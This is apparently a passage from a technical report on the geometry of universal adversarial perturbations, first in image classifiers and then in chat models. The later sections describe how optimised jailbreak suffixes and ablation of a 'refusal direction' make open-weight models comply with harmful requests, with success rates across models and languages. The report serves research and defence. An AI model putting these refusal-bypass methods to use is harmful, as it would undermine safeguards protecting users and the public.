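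κ‖v − r‖² + r·(v − r) ≥ 0

Here r is r(x), with length 1. Since v is perpendicular to r, the first term is κ(t² + 1) and the second is −1. The step therefore crosses once

t ≥ √(1/κ − 1)

For κ = 0.01 this is √99, or about 10. For κ = 0.1 it is 3, and for κ = 0.001 about 32.

The model has two small errors, neither of which affects the reasoning. It omits the factor of ½ that a second-order expansion has in front of the Hessian, so its boundary is a circle of radius 1/(2κ) instead of the usual 1/κ. With a radius of 1/κ, the crossing is at √(2/κ − 1), which is about 14 for κ = 0.01. The printed statement of the model also has its inequality reversed, though the proof uses the correct one.

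The two claims about linearity are compatible under the same numbers. With κ = 0.01 and the usual radius, the boundary departs from a flat one by 0.005 over a sideways distance of 1, so an attacker working on one photograph at that scale can ignore the bend. Over a sideways distance of 14, the boundary departs from a flat one by as much as the distance between the photograph and the boundary.

Curvature also removes the difficulty with signs that limited Theorem 1. Both v and −v can reach a boundary that curls towards x on both sides of z, so a fixed vector no longer has to point the right way for each photograph. Reversing the vector can therefore help distinguish the two explanations, in images or anywhere else. The reversed vector should work about as well as the original if the cause is shared curvature, but should mostly fail if the original works because the normals point the same way.

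### The theorem for curved boundaries

The 2017 theorem extends this description from one plane to a shared subspace. As in Theorem 1, every photograph is at distance 1 from the boundary.

**Theorem 2.** Let S be a subspace with m dimensions, and let κ be positive. Suppose that, for almost every photograph x, a random unit vector v from S has this property with probability at least 1 − β: in every direction within the plane of r(x) and v, the second derivative of G at the nearest boundary point, divided by ‖∇G‖, is at least κ. Suppose also that the curved model holds up to the length

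ρ = (1/κ) · √( 2 ln(2/δ) / m ) + 1/√κ

Then some vector no longer than ρ changes the labels of a share of at least 1 − δ − β of photographs.

The vector here is a universal perturbation, not only a universal direction. The theorem assumes nothing about the normals and requires curvature only along most directions in S. However, the condition covers every direction in each plane, including the normal itself, which is more than the sideways step needed.

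The proof again draws a vector at random from S. Write it as ρu, where u is a unit vector. The crossing condition expands to

κρ² + (1 − 2κ)ρ(u·r) + κ − 1 ≥ 0

The first term comes from the bend and is positive whichever way u points. The second comes from the tilt of u towards or away from the boundary. It can have either sign, but for a random u in m dimensions its size is rarely much more than ρ/√m. At ρ = 1/√κ the bend alone covers the distance to the boundary, and the rest of the bound is extra length to offset a tilt away from it. As with Theorem 1, if random vectors succeed on average, at least one must succeed.

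With κ = 0.01, m = 100, δ = 0.2 and β = 0, Theorem 2 gives a bound of 21 + 10, or about 31. Theorem 1 gave 82 for the same m and δ, and guaranteed only a direction. Restoring the missing factor of ½ raises the 31 to 57. At κ = 0.001 the bound is 246, so Theorem 2 improves on Theorem 1 only if the boundary bends enough.

Increasing the subspace's size m lengthens the required vector in Theorem 1, because the normals are spread more thinly, but shortens it in Theorem 2, because an unlucky tilt becomes less likely. However, few directions are strongly curved, so enlarging S soon brings in flat ones and lowers κ.

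### The test on LeNet

To find a suitable S, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues averaged the Hessians at the boundary points nearest to 100 CIFAR-10 training photographs, keeping only the part parallel to the boundary. They let S be the span of the directions along which this average was most positive. For 1,000 photographs not used in the calculation, the boundary was positively curved along S on average, provided S had few dimensions.

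Random vectors from this S fooled LeNet on nearly 85 per cent of new photographs, more than vectors from the span of the normals did. The vectors were a fifth as long as the random noise needed to fool the network on most photographs. The 2016 algorithm needed at least 2,000 photographs to do about as well.

By the √d rule, random noise for CIFAR-10 has to be about 55 times as long as the distance to the boundary, and a fifth of that is about 11 times the distance. In the theorem's model, a sideways step of that length crosses the boundary if κ is at least 1/122. The explanation therefore needs only a gentle bend, like that of a circle with a radius about 60 times the distance to the boundary.

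Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues ran a second check on CaffeNet, one of the ImageNet networks. They computed a universal perturbation with the 2016 algorithm and plotted the boundary in planes containing that perturbation and the normal to the boundary at each photograph. The boundary curved strongly towards the photographs in these planes, but was nearly flat when a random direction replaced the perturbation. Because the algorithm does not look for curvature, this result is better evidence than the LeNet test alone.

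The experiment supports the theorem's qualitative prediction, that random vectors from a positively curved subspace fool the network, but it does not test the predicted length. The theorem requires a minimum curvature for most directions at almost every photograph, which is a stronger condition than a positive average. The measured average also leaves out the division by ‖∇G‖, so its size cannot serve as κ in the bound.

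The curved directions also overlap with the normals. If 0.6 of the length of a minimal perturbation lies in the shared curved subspace, a vector from that subspace points partly towards the boundary for some photographs, and partly along it. Some of the 85 per cent may therefore come from movement towards the boundary rather than from its curvature.

Reversing the vector helps to distinguish a bend in the class score from a tilt. In *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*, Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018) computed the curved directions separately for each class and tracked the class scores along them. On four combinations of network and dataset, moving far enough in either direction along the most positively curved vector raised the associated class's score above all the others. The score was often roughly symmetric about some point, as one would expect from a bend but not a tilt. In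 one example, adding faint diamond stripes to an image of a deer makes the network classify it as a frog.

Two further predictions held. Flat directions had a negligible effect on the scores. Negatively curved directions moved photographs out of the associated class, because the boundary bends the opposite way for a point on its other side.

Jetley and colleagues interpreted the geometry differently. They found that the networks use these same directions to recognise the classes, so removing the response to them also lowers accuracy. On this view, a shared curved direction is a feature the network has learned for a class, and a universal perturbation adds that feature to images that don't contain the object.

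### The 2026 measurements

LeNet is tiny and very old, but *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues, 2026) reports much more detailed measurements on larger networks. These are mainly of two versions of ResNet-50, one with ordinary training on CIFAR-10 and one with adversarial training, which means it also learned from adversarial examples.

For each of 100 test photographs, they searched for the shortest perturbation that changes the label, then repeated the search for up to 50 directions, each perpendicular to all the earlier ones. They also measured the distance to the boundary along 100 random directions within the subspaces that these perturbations span. They measured curvature on 50 of the photographs, using the first ten directions for each.

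The boundary was close in many directions. With ordinary training, a perturbation of length 0.25 (for pixel values between 0 and 1) reached the boundary for about 98 per cent of the photographs along the first direction and 89 per cent along the tenth. The distance to the boundary grew slowly and smoothly as the subspace gained dimensions, and the boundary was usually close in directions between the axes too. Paiton and colleagues take this as evidence against the idea that adversarial examples sit in isolated pockets.

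Close boundaries in 50 perpendicular directions also suggest that the boundaries bend. With ten classes, a photograph has at most nine boundaries with rival classes. If all nine were flat, an exact search would exhaust their normals in at most nine steps, and every later direction would run parallel to all of them and never cross one. Such a search is only approximate in a deep network, so the boundaries could still be flat if it missed the true normals by a wide margin.

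The direct measurements of curvature support the 2017 picture less well. In agreement with the earlier work, every boundary point had both positive and negative principal curvatures, and the boundary curved much more within the adversarial subspaces than within random ones. But in the ordinary network the *mean* curvature tended to be negative, both over all directions and within the adversarial subspaces.

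Paiton and colleagues also criticise the formulas that earlier researchers used. They tested two of them on spheres, whose principal curvatures are all 1/R, and neither gave the right answer. One formula, from a 2016 paper by Poole and colleagues, was off by 1/(nR) in n dimensions in every test. Averaging n − 1 correct values with one spurious zero, for the direction of the normal, would produce exactly this error, which hardly matters with 3,072 dimensions.

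The other formula, from Moosavi-Dezfooli's 2019 thesis, produces very large errors. As printed, it does not scale the gradient to unit length before projecting it out, and the 2017 paper on classification regions contains the same mistake. Paiton and colleagues acknowledge that the original calculations may still have been correct. The mistake does not affect the fooling rates on LeNet, which come from counting labels.

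### Adversarial training flattens the boundary

In the 2026 measurements, the kind of training mattered considerably more than the network's architecture or accuracy. Adversarial training moved the boundary away from the photographs. A perturbation of length 0.5 along the first direction changed the label of every photograph for the ordinary ResNet-50, but of only about 28 per cent for the adversarially trained one. Adversarial training also made the boundary flatter, both near adversarial examples and between pairs of test photographs. The flattening was much weaker within random subspaces, where there was little curvature to remove.

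*Curvature Dynamic Black-box Attack* (Sun, 2025) reached the same result with a different method, which estimates curvature from a network's predicted labels alone. On ImageNet, the boundary of an ordinary ResNet-50 was roughly 3 to 20 times as curved as those of three adversarially trained versions, depending on the version and the distance from the photograph. The estimate is the inverse of a fitted radius, so it gives the magnitude of the curvature but not its sign.

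These comparisons cannot show that flattening protects a network, because training also changed the distance to the boundary. For a photograph at distance D from a boundary of curvature κ, a sideways step has to be about √(2D/κ) long to cross it. Quadrupling D or dividing κ by four doubles that length. Separating the two effects requires networks trained with a direct penalty on curvature, which this report discusses with the evidence on defences.

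### Does a negative mean contradict the theorem?

A negative mean curvature over the whole space of images does not contradict Theorem 2, which concerns a few chosen directions. Suppose that 50 of the 3,071 principal curvatures at a CIFAR-10 photograph are equal to 1 and the others are all −0.05. The mean is about −0.03, but the boundary still bends strongly towards the photograph in a 50-dimensional subspace. In a random direction, the boundary bends slightly away on average, which makes random noise a little weaker still.

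Moosavi-Dezfooli and his co-authors knew about the negative mean when they published the theorem. Their paper on classification regions, from the same year, reports it for a wide range of networks and even puts it to use. An adversarial example lies just across the boundary from the original photograph, so from there the mean curvature should have the opposite sign. The sign alone correctly identified 97 per cent of original photographs and 96 per cent of perturbed ones on LeNet. (One table in that paper prints the two signs the wrong way round, but the text and the measurements by Paiton and colleagues agree that the mean is negative near originals.)

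The negative mean curvature within the adversarial subspaces is harder to dismiss. Those subspaces have only ten dimensions, so thousands of slightly negative values can't be outweighing a few positive ones. The boundary is also closest to the photograph in these directions, where one might have expected it to curve towards the photograph.

A limit that Paiton and colleagues point out may partly explain the negative mean curvature. At the boundary point nearest to a photograph, a positive bend must have a radius larger than the distance D, because with a tighter bend some other part of the boundary would be nearer. Positive curvature therefore cannot exceed 1/D there. Negative curvature has no such limit, which pulls the mean down wherever the boundary bends strongly. It is unclear how much of the negative mean this explains.

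Paiton and colleagues built a separate subspace for each photograph from its own shortest perturbations, but the theorem needs one subspace that works for nearly all photographs. They also measured curvature only at single points, whereas the theorem's condition concerns the boundary's shape over the full length of the universal perturbation, which on LeNet was about 11 times the distance to the boundary. A boundary can curve away from a photograph near the closest point and still curve back towards it further out.

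The 2026 results don't contradict Theorem 2, but they weaken a common summary of it, that networks are vulnerable where their boundaries are positively curved. Strong curvature does go with vulnerability in all of these studies, but the curvature is negative on average, even in the directions where a photograph is easiest to attack. The evidence that boundaries curve positively along *shared* directions still comes mainly from small networks of 2017 and 2018. The natural way to test whether this holds for modern networks would be to measure curvature in a shared subspace of one, out to the length of an actual universal perturbation.

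## From adding pixels to appending tokens

Both theorems about images concern x + v, a photograph plus a fixed pattern. Adding a suffix to a chat request is not a sum of this kind, because the suffix appends tokens instead of changing the existing ones. Applying the geometry to jailbreaks therefore requires substitutes for the sum, the cap on the length of v, and the label that v changes.

### Triggers and suffixes

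The closest counterpart in text to a universal perturbation is a vector that Gao and Oates describe in *Universal Adversarial Perturbation for Text Classification* (2019). They trained BERT, an early language model, to classify texts. Because texts differ in length, they added the same small vector to the embedding of every token. This lowered the classifier's accuracy on film reviews from 92.9 to 58.5 per cent, while a random vector of the same magnitude left it at 93.1. A vector computed from a tenth of the training data was as effective as one computed from nine tenths. These results closely resemble those on images.

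No user can type such a vector, though, because shifted embeddings do not generally correspond to any tokens (*MixAT*, 2025). Zou and colleagues found it fairly easy to attack chat models with freely adjustable vectors, but these too typically have no counterpart in text.

Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, searched for actual tokens instead. A *trigger* is a short token sequence that makes a model produce a chosen output when someone attaches it to almost any input. They called triggers a new form of universal perturbation, and the objective is indeed similar:

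choose t to minimise the average of L(y, f(t, x)) over inputs x

Here f(t, x) is the model's output for trigger t followed by input x, and the loss L is large when the model gives the target output y a low probability. The number of tokens in t takes the place of the cap ξ.

Tokens are discrete, but the model turns each one into a vector, and the loss has a gradient with respect to that vector. The gradient gives a linear estimate of how replacing the token with another would change the loss. The search uses these estimates to pick promising replacements, then repeats.

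One of the tests used pairs of sentences, where the model has to decide whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Adding a single word before the second sentence made one model label 99.43 per cent of the pairs where the second did follow as contradictions. Wallace and colleagues attributed this to the training data, where the most effective words occurred unusually often in contradictions. Words chosen for that reason alone reduced the model's accuracy to below 4 per cent. This fits the view of Jetley and colleagues that a universal perturbation adds a feature the network has learned for a class. The reverse attack, making unrelated or contradictory pairs look as if the second sentence followed, largely failed. Wallace and colleagues suspected that models rely there on words the two sentences share, which no fixed word can supply for every pair.

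In 2023 Zou and colleagues applied the same idea to refusal. Their loss for one request p and suffix s is

L(p, s) = −log P(target opening | p, s)

The target is an opening phrase that agrees to help and restates the request, so the objective covers only how the reply begins, on the expectation that a model that has begun to comply will continue. For a universal suffix, the search lowers the sum of this loss over many requests.

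They optimised one suffix on 25 requests and tried it on 100 others. It worked on 98 of them for Vicuna-7B and on 84 for Llama-2-7B-Chat, both small open models. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, the shared suffix did better than suffixes optimised for a single request each, which worked on only 56 requests out of 100. The 5.5 per cent rate given earlier was for the larger Llama-2 70B on a different test.

That would be very odd with images, because a universal perturbation that changes the label of x can't be shorter than r(x). An attack computed for x alone should therefore do at least as well under the same limit on length. The two tests on Llama-2 may not have used the same requests, but a gap this large suggests that the search often misses suffixes that exist. A failed search is therefore only weak evidence that a request lies far from any boundary.

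Attacks are harder to find in text than in images, partly because gradients are less reliable for text. Replacing a token is a much larger change than shifting a pixel by a few levels, and a linear estimate can be badly wrong over that distance. Goodfellow and colleagues fooled image classifiers with a single gradient-based step, but Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) write in *Position* that discrete search over text is close to random search.

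### No measure of size, and no label

For images, the cap on ‖v‖ ensures that a change of label is an error. Without it, an attacker could turn a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog, which Rando and colleagues point out is not an interesting attack. Researchers on jailbreaks almost always leave the input unbounded, because a harmful reply is a failure whatever the input was. Zou and colleagues counted this as an advantage, since no change to the text *should* unlock harmful content and nobody has to check whether the altered text still means the same thing. Unbounded input still allows degenerate cases, such as a user supplying a harmful passage and asking the model to repeat it, which reveals no new weakness. Bounds on text do exist, but *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that most methods using them were developed for conventional models such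 as sentence classifiers.

The cap on perturbation size also made universal perturbations surprising, because random noise of the same length hardly worked. Token count is a poor substitute for this cap, since two suffixes with the same number of tokens can affect the model to very different degrees. The fairest baselines are probably random suffixes with the same number of tokens and, inside the model, random vectors of the same length as the change the suffix causes. If random suffixes worked nearly as well as optimised ones, there would be no special direction to explain.

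The output is also difficult to classify, because a person or a second model has to judge a whole reply. Rando and colleagues object that many automatic judges count any reply that isn't a refusal as a successful jailbreak, even if it is harmless. A study that uses such a judge finds the boundary between refusals and other replies, which may differ from the boundary between harmless and harmful replies.

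### Where a boundary could be

To define a decision boundary, we need a space in which every prompt is a point. The obvious choices are the token embeddings, the probabilities of the first reply token, and the activations at some layer.

If each embedding has k entries, a text of n tokens is a point with n·k coordinates. Appending a suffix of m tokens adds m·k coordinates rather than moving the point, so the requests with and without the suffix lie in different spaces, and no distance is defined between them. One could reserve the extra positions in advance and compare suffixes of the same length, but almost every point in that space corresponds to no text.

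The first reply token is the closest match to image classification, because the model computes a score for every token. One could place the boundary where the highest-scoring refusal opener ties with the highest-scoring alternative. In a standard transformer, each score is a weighted sum of the entries of the final activation (after a rescaling step), so the boundary between any two tokens is exactly flat in the space of those activations. Any curvature comes from the layers that turn the text into that activation.

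There is good evidence that the opening of a reply affects whether the rest is safe. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) finds that the token probabilities of Llama and Gemma models with and without safety training differ most at the first few tokens of the reply. Even a model without safety training is likely to continue safely if its reply begins with a refusal phrase.

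But the first token alone is a poor guide to whether a model will comply. A reply can begin neutrally and still refuse, since the first refusing token typically appears somewhere within the first 20 tokens, according to earlier work cited in *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025). Zou and colleagues also noted that a suffix could make a willing first token more likely by withdrawing the request and asking for something harmless, in which case the model would produce nothing forbidden.

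Using activations at a template token avoids the problem of varying length. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) finds that signs of a model's safety assessment are concentrated at the template tokens that open its turn, where a flat boundary separates harmful from harmless text well. This result is very favourable to the geometric account, but the boundary between harmful and harmless text is not necessarily the boundary between refusing and complying.

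The researcher still has to choose where to read the activation. *COSMIC* (2025) computes a candidate refusal direction at every layer for each of the last five template tokens, which makes 160 candidates in a model with 32 layers, and then selects one. A bad choice can be misleading. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) computed a harm direction from activations at the last token of the instruction. In 71 of 75 training runs, a prompt's position along this direction depended mostly on which token the instruction ended with. Reading activations at fixed template tokens avoids this problem.

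An activation read before the reply begins also misses whatever happens later. *First Token Matters* (2026) tracks the component of the activation along a refusal direction in reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before answering. In some of these models, the component drops around the first generated token, and on harmful requests the drop is associated with unsafe replies. One model also showed a noticeable drop on harmless requests, so the drop is an imperfect signal of unsafe replies.

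Finally, most points in activation space don't correspond to any prompt. A model with a limited context window accepts a finite number of prompts, which produce only finitely many activations in a continuous space. *Steering* means adding a vector to a model's activations while it runs. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) proved in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* that a steered activation almost surely matches no prompt's activation, even if the vector is a difference of mean activations like the refusal direction. The proof assumes smooth networks with random starting weights, and it ignores rounding.

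But exact equality is a very strict test. A prompt can cause the same behaviour as a steered activation if it reaches the same side of the boundary, even at a different point. Mishra and colleagues leave open how close prompts can come. On three models with about a billion parameters or fewer, though, they found that the steered activations stayed well away from those of any token they tried. The nearest text was usually the original prompt, which the model still answered normally.

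### Displacement, push and margin

Despite these losses, activations are the best available space, because a suffix acts as a movement there. Let a(p) be the activation for request p at a chosen layer and template token, and let a(p, s) be the activation at the same layer and token when suffix s follows the request. The *displacement* is

d(p, s) = a(p, s) − a(p)

This replaces the fixed vector v.

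Now suppose the boundary is flat. Let u be the unit normal on the side of refusal, so that the model refuses when u·a is greater than some constant b. The request then has a *margin* and the suffix has a push:

margin(p) = u·a(p) − b

push(p, s) = −u·d(p, s)

The margin is the distance from the request to the boundary. Adding the suffix lowers u·a by exactly the push, so the suffix succeeds when the push exceeds the margin. Ball and colleagues define the suffix push in the same way, with the refusal direction as u, but they don't scale it to unit length. Their *orthogonal shift* is the length of the part of the displacement at right angles to that direction.

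Here is an invented example with one suffix and four requests:

| Request | Margin | Push | Distance past the boundary | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 4.5 | 2.5 | complies |
| B | 3 | 4.0 | 1.0 | complies |
| C | 4 | 3.5 | −0.5 | refuses |
| D | 6 | 4.8 | −1.2 | refuses |

The suffix pushes two of the four requests across the boundary, for an attack success rate of 50 per cent. Request D receives the largest push but still falls short because it has the largest margin. If the search had optimised this suffix for D, the suffix would have failed on D and worked on two other requests. Ball and colleagues observed this pattern in real suffixes, and varying margins can explain it.

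The variation in the pushes also matters. Their average is 4.2, and a fixed vector with that push would carry A, B and C across. Treating a suffix's average displacement as a universal perturbation would thus predict a success rate of 75 per cent instead of 50.

The most important difference from images is that a suffix can move some requests further towards the boundary than others even if every request has the same normal. A universal perturbation is identical for every photograph, so how far it moves each one towards its boundary varies only with the normal.

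The reason lies in attention. Take one attention head (one of the parallel units that make up an attention step) in the first layer, and let o be its output at the template token without a suffix. If a share α of the head's attention goes to the suffix, the output becomes

(1 − α)·o + α·c

where c is the weighted average of what the suffix tokens contribute. The change is α(c − o). The vector o depends on the request, and so does α, because the suffix competes with the request's tokens for attention. In later layers c varies too, since the suffix tokens have by then taken in information from the request. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) describes the same effect for trained vectors placed before an input, which reweight the original attention output and add a contribution that depends on the input.

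A steering vector is the true counterpart of a fixed image pattern, since it adds the same displacement to the model's activations for every prompt. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) built steering vectors for a range of behaviours from seven types of prompt. All seven types worked on average, but their effects differed greatly between samples and were often the opposite of what was intended. The vectors worked better when the activation differences used to compute them pointed in similar directions, much as a universal perturbation needs correlated normals to the decision boundary. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) computes a separate strength for each activation, instead of using a constant vector, to imitate the effect of a prompt more closely.

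The example leaves out the orthogonal shift, which is correct only if the boundary is flat. If the boundary bends towards a request with curvature κ, an orthogonal shift of length t along the bend reduces the push needed by about κt²/2. Request C is 0.5 short, so a shift of 10 would carry it across if κ were slightly above 0.01. For D, κ would have to exceed 0.024. If orthogonal shift helps suffixes succeed, then, the boundary may be curved. It could equally be that u is not quite the right normal, so some of the real push is counted as orthogonal shift.

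### Four premises

With displacements in place of v, the explanation from vision depends on four premises about refusal:

1. A boundary between refusal and compliance exists in a space where the attack acts as a displacement.
2. The normals of this boundary, or the directions in which it curves, are shared across prompts.
3. Successful attacks move prompts along these shared directions.
4. Intervening on the directions changes whether the model refuses.

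The first premise is true by definition for an image classifier. For a chat model, it is an empirical claim that the side of the boundary an activation lies on predicts the reply, and this could hold at one layer and fail at another.

The second premise corresponds to the singular-value test on CaffeNet and to the shared curved directions on LeNet. It would be false if each kind of forbidden request had its own unrelated normal. A suffix might then still work on many requests, but it would need to produce a suitable displacement for each.

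The third premise is separate because a model can have a shared refusal direction that attacks do not use. Mishra and colleagues offer a small example with Llama-3.2-1B, in which they placed up to 64 answered harmful requests before a new one. As they added more, the model complied more often, but its activations moved further from those produced by steering against refusal. The two methods seem to produce compliance in different ways. This is not conclusive, because the researchers measured total distance, which can grow even if both methods change the component along the refusal direction in the same way.

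The fourth premise is needed because activations might move along a direction as a result of the model being about to comply, rather than causing it to comply. In vision, adding random vectors from the shared subspaces changed labels, which rules this out. Researchers can run the same test on a chat model by steering, but a positive result does not establish the third premise, because it does not show that any text can do what steering does. Mishra and colleagues tested a version of Llama-3-8B trained to withstand disturbances to its activations. A simple text-only attack succeeded on none of 572 harmful prompts, while steering succeeded on 91 per cent of them.

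### An early proposal without a boundary

Subhash, Bialas and colleagues (2023) gave the first geometric explanation of triggers in language models in *Why do universal adversarial attacks work on large language models?*, without using any of the concepts above. They proposed that a trigger behaves like an embedding of the text it elicits. On this view, a nonsensical string makes a model write racist text because the model represents the string much as it would represent racist text, and continues from there.

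They tested the idea on the 117-million-parameter version of GPT-2. They collected ten groups of sentences, including variants of one trigger from Wallace and colleagues, the racist text used to create it, other racist text and sentences on unrelated subjects. They averaged the final-layer vectors of each sentence's tokens to get a point with 768 coordinates. They then reduced the number of dimensions with UMAP, a method designed to keep neighbouring points together. In three dimensions, the trigger variants formed a tight cluster with the racist text, apart from the other groups. On average, the trigger also stayed closest to racist text when they kept as many as 250 dimensions and when they used other distance measures.

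The evidence is weak. Subhash and colleagues warned that reducing the dimensions may give an incomplete picture, and they tested triggers on only three topics. The triggers also contained words related to their topics, so their averages might well have landed near text on the same topic regardless of why the triggers worked. Word order also mattered a great deal. Only 6 of the 24 possible orders of the words in the main trigger led to coherent racist text, and an average over tokens captures such a difference only crudely.

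The other two triggers, on vaccination and the flat Earth, lay close to the conspiracy theories they were meant to elicit, but also close to sentences arguing the opposite, and the model sometimes wrote the opposite. A trigger's closeness to a topic evidently did not determine which position the model took on it. GPT-2 also has no training to refuse, so even a much stronger version of this result would show only how a trigger steers the model to a subject, not how a suffix stops a chat model from refusing.

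## The refusal direction as a shared normal

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed a normal for each photograph and then looked for what the normals had in common. Researchers studying refusal instead derived a single vector from averages over many prompts. Changing a model's activations along this vector switches refusal off or on, which makes it the obvious candidate for a shared normal in chat models. But an average can hide large differences in direction between individual prompts.

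### Computing the direction

Arditi and colleagues ran each model on 128 harmful instructions and 128 harmless ones. They recorded the activation at every layer for every template token that follows the instruction. For one layer and one template token, let μ be the mean activation over the harmful prompts and ν the mean over the harmless ones. The candidate vector is

r = μ − ν

Its length is the distance between the two means. Every combination of layer and template token gives its own candidate.

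To choose one, they tried out the candidates on 32 further harmful prompts and 32 further harmless ones. Generating a full reply each time would have taken a lot of computing, so they used a shortcut. Each model opens most of its refusals with the same one or two tokens, such as the "I" of "I cannot". If P is the total probability of those tokens at the start of the reply, the score for prompt p is

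F(p) = log P − log(1 − P)

F is positive when the model is more likely than not to open with a refusing token. Arditi and colleagues chose the candidate whose removal lowered F the most on harmful prompts. They considered only candidates that made F positive on average for harmless prompts when added, and that left the model's predictions on harmless prompts almost unchanged when removed. They also excluded the last fifth of the layers, where a candidate might only stop the model from writing the word "I".

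The chosen layer ranged from about a quarter to more than three quarters of the way through the network, depending on the model. Chat models lack a refusal score, but F can also serve as one, at least for the opening of a reply. F = 0 then defines a boundary.

### Switching refusal off and on

Arditi and colleagues tested the chosen vectors on 13 open-weight chat models, whose weights anyone can download. The models came from five families and had between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters.

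In one test, researchers set the component of every activation along the refusal direction r to zero while the model wrote its reply. The models normally refused nearly all of the 100 harmful requests in the test set, which covered ten categories from fraud to privacy. With the component removed, refusal rates fell sharply and the models gave unsafe replies.

The other test added the refusal direction r to the activations at one layer while the models responded to 100 harmless requests. The models now refused requests they would normally answer. When asked for three health benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B refused on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

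For these models, the direction helps cause refusal, but it is less clear what the direction represents. The models refused nearly all the harmful prompts and answered nearly all the harmless ones, so a difference between the two groups could reflect the harmfulness of the prompts as easily as the refusal. The reply about yoga hints that the direction represents harm, since the model gave a reason for refusing that would make sense only for a dangerous request. Arditi and colleagues say that the direction might stand for "harm" or "danger", or for nothing that has a simple name.

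Adding r steers every prompt with the same vector, so it is the counterpart of a universal perturbation. Removing r subtracts each prompt's component along r, so the amount differs between prompts.

The comparison with images is weaker on size. A universal perturbation is very short, but r is as long as the gap between the average harmless prompt and the average harmful one. Adding r therefore moves a typical harmless prompt into the middle of the harmful ones, where a refusal is not very surprising. This is a bit like adding the difference between an average day picture and an average night picture to an image, which would change it visibly. Removing r is more informative, because the selection rule required that removing it barely disturb the model on harmless prompts.

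Removing the refusal direction did not always work, though. On a separate set of 159 harmful requests, Llama-2 70B without the direction complied with 63 per cent, but with only 4 per cent when its standard system prompt, which asks for safe and ethical answers, came before the request. The compliance rates of two Qwen models changed by only a few points when the same prompt replaced their own. In Llama-2, at least, something other than this direction can sustain a refusal.

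### One direction in fourteen languages

If the direction belonged to the wording of English requests, it should fail in other languages. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, tested this by machine-translating harmful and harmless prompts into 13 other languages, with 572 harmful test prompts in each. Before they changed anything, the models already differed greatly between languages. These are the shares of harmful prompts, in per cent, with which three models complied in six of the languages:

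| Model | English | German | Chinese | Thai | Korean | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 1.9 | 3.5 | 11.9 | 10.0 | 29.2 | 82.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 9.6 | 13.5 | 14.9 | 21.0 | 23.4 | 74.0 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 0.4 | 1.4 | 3.1 | 4.5 | 7.9 | 56.6 |

Wang and colleagues then computed the refusal direction from English prompts alone and removed it while the models answered in all 14 languages. Compliance rose substantially in every language and every model they tried. Even in Yoruba, where Gemma-2 9B already complied with 57 per cent of the prompts, compliance rose to 87 per cent.

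The refusal direction does not have to come from English prompts. On the three models in the table, removing a direction computed from German, Chinese or Thai prompts raised compliance to around 90 per cent or more in every language where the models had refused reliably. The directions from different languages were also roughly parallel, most clearly near the layer from which Wang and colleagues had extracted them. The Yoruba direction was the exception and transferred poorly to most other languages. When a model rarely refuses in a language, researchers have few refusals to average over when they compute the direction.

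The languages seem to share something like a normal but differ in their margins. A prompt in Korean or Yoruba may start closer to the boundary than its English original, or already be past it. Wang and colleagues offer a related explanation, that models separate harmful from harmless prompts less cleanly outside English. They measured this separation with the silhouette score, which approaches 1 when each point lies much closer to its own group than to the other group, and is near 0 when the groups overlap. For Llama-3.1 8B, the score was 0.50 in English, 0.22 in German and 0.23 in Chinese.

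Their own results show that separation cannot be the whole explanation. The silhouette score for Yoruba on the same model was 0.32, well above German's, yet the model complied with 83 per cent of harmful prompts in Yoruba and 3.5 per cent in German. Qwen2.5 7B shows the same reversal. Two groups of prompts can be far apart and still both lie on the compliant side of the boundary. A silhouette score can't detect this because it doesn't depend on where the boundary is.

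Wang and colleagues also compared harmful prompts that a model had answered with harmful prompts it had refused, which avoids confusing harm with refusal. In each of six languages, they subtracted the mean activation of the refused prompts from that of the answered ones. Adding this vector made the models answer between 20 and 100 per cent of the prompts they had refused. Subtracting it made them refuse at least 75 per cent of the prompts they had answered. Some of these figures rest on very few prompts. Gemma-2 9B, for example, had answered only about eight of the German prompts (1.4 per cent).

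The prompts in the 14 languages are translations of the same requests, so this experiment varies the wording and script but not the kind of harm. The evidence that one direction covers different kinds of harm comes from the ten categories in the English test.

### A mean difference is not a normal

Suppose that harmful and harmless prompts form two groups of activations, and that both groups spread out around their means in the same way. The *covariance matrix* S describes this spread. Its diagonal entries are the variances along each axis, and the other entries show how the axes vary together. If the groups are bell-shaped, the flat boundary that makes the fewest errors has the normal

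n = S⁻¹(μ − ν)

*Classification of high-dimensional data with spiked covariance matrix structure* (2021) calls this the Bayes direction. The plain difference μ − ν is the normal of a cruder classifier that assigns each point to the nearer mean. *Direction-Projection-Permutation for High Dimensional Hypothesis Tests* (2013) lists both directions as ways to separate two groups. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) points out that they are the same if both groups spread equally in all directions.

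For an example with unequal spread, let the mean difference be (1, 1), with a variance of 1 along the first axis and 4 along the second:

S = diag(1, 4)

n = S⁻¹(1, 1) = (1, 0.25)

The second axis counts for less because a gap of 1 is less informative where the points vary more. The cosine of the angle between the two directions is

(1·1 + 1·0.25) / (√2 · √1.0625) ≈ 0.857

so they lie about 31 degrees apart. If the groups are equally common, the boundary perpendicular to the mean difference misclassifies 33 per cent of points, compared with 29 per cent for the best boundary.

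The gap can be much wider. With a mean difference of (1, 10) and variances of 1 and 100, the angle between the mean difference and the best boundary's normal is 79 degrees, so the mean difference is almost parallel to the boundary. Researchers have little reason to expect equal spread in a residual stream with thousands of entries. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) uses one direction to study the other, but only in a regime where the two are strongly correlated. Researchers have to measure whether a given chat model is in that regime.

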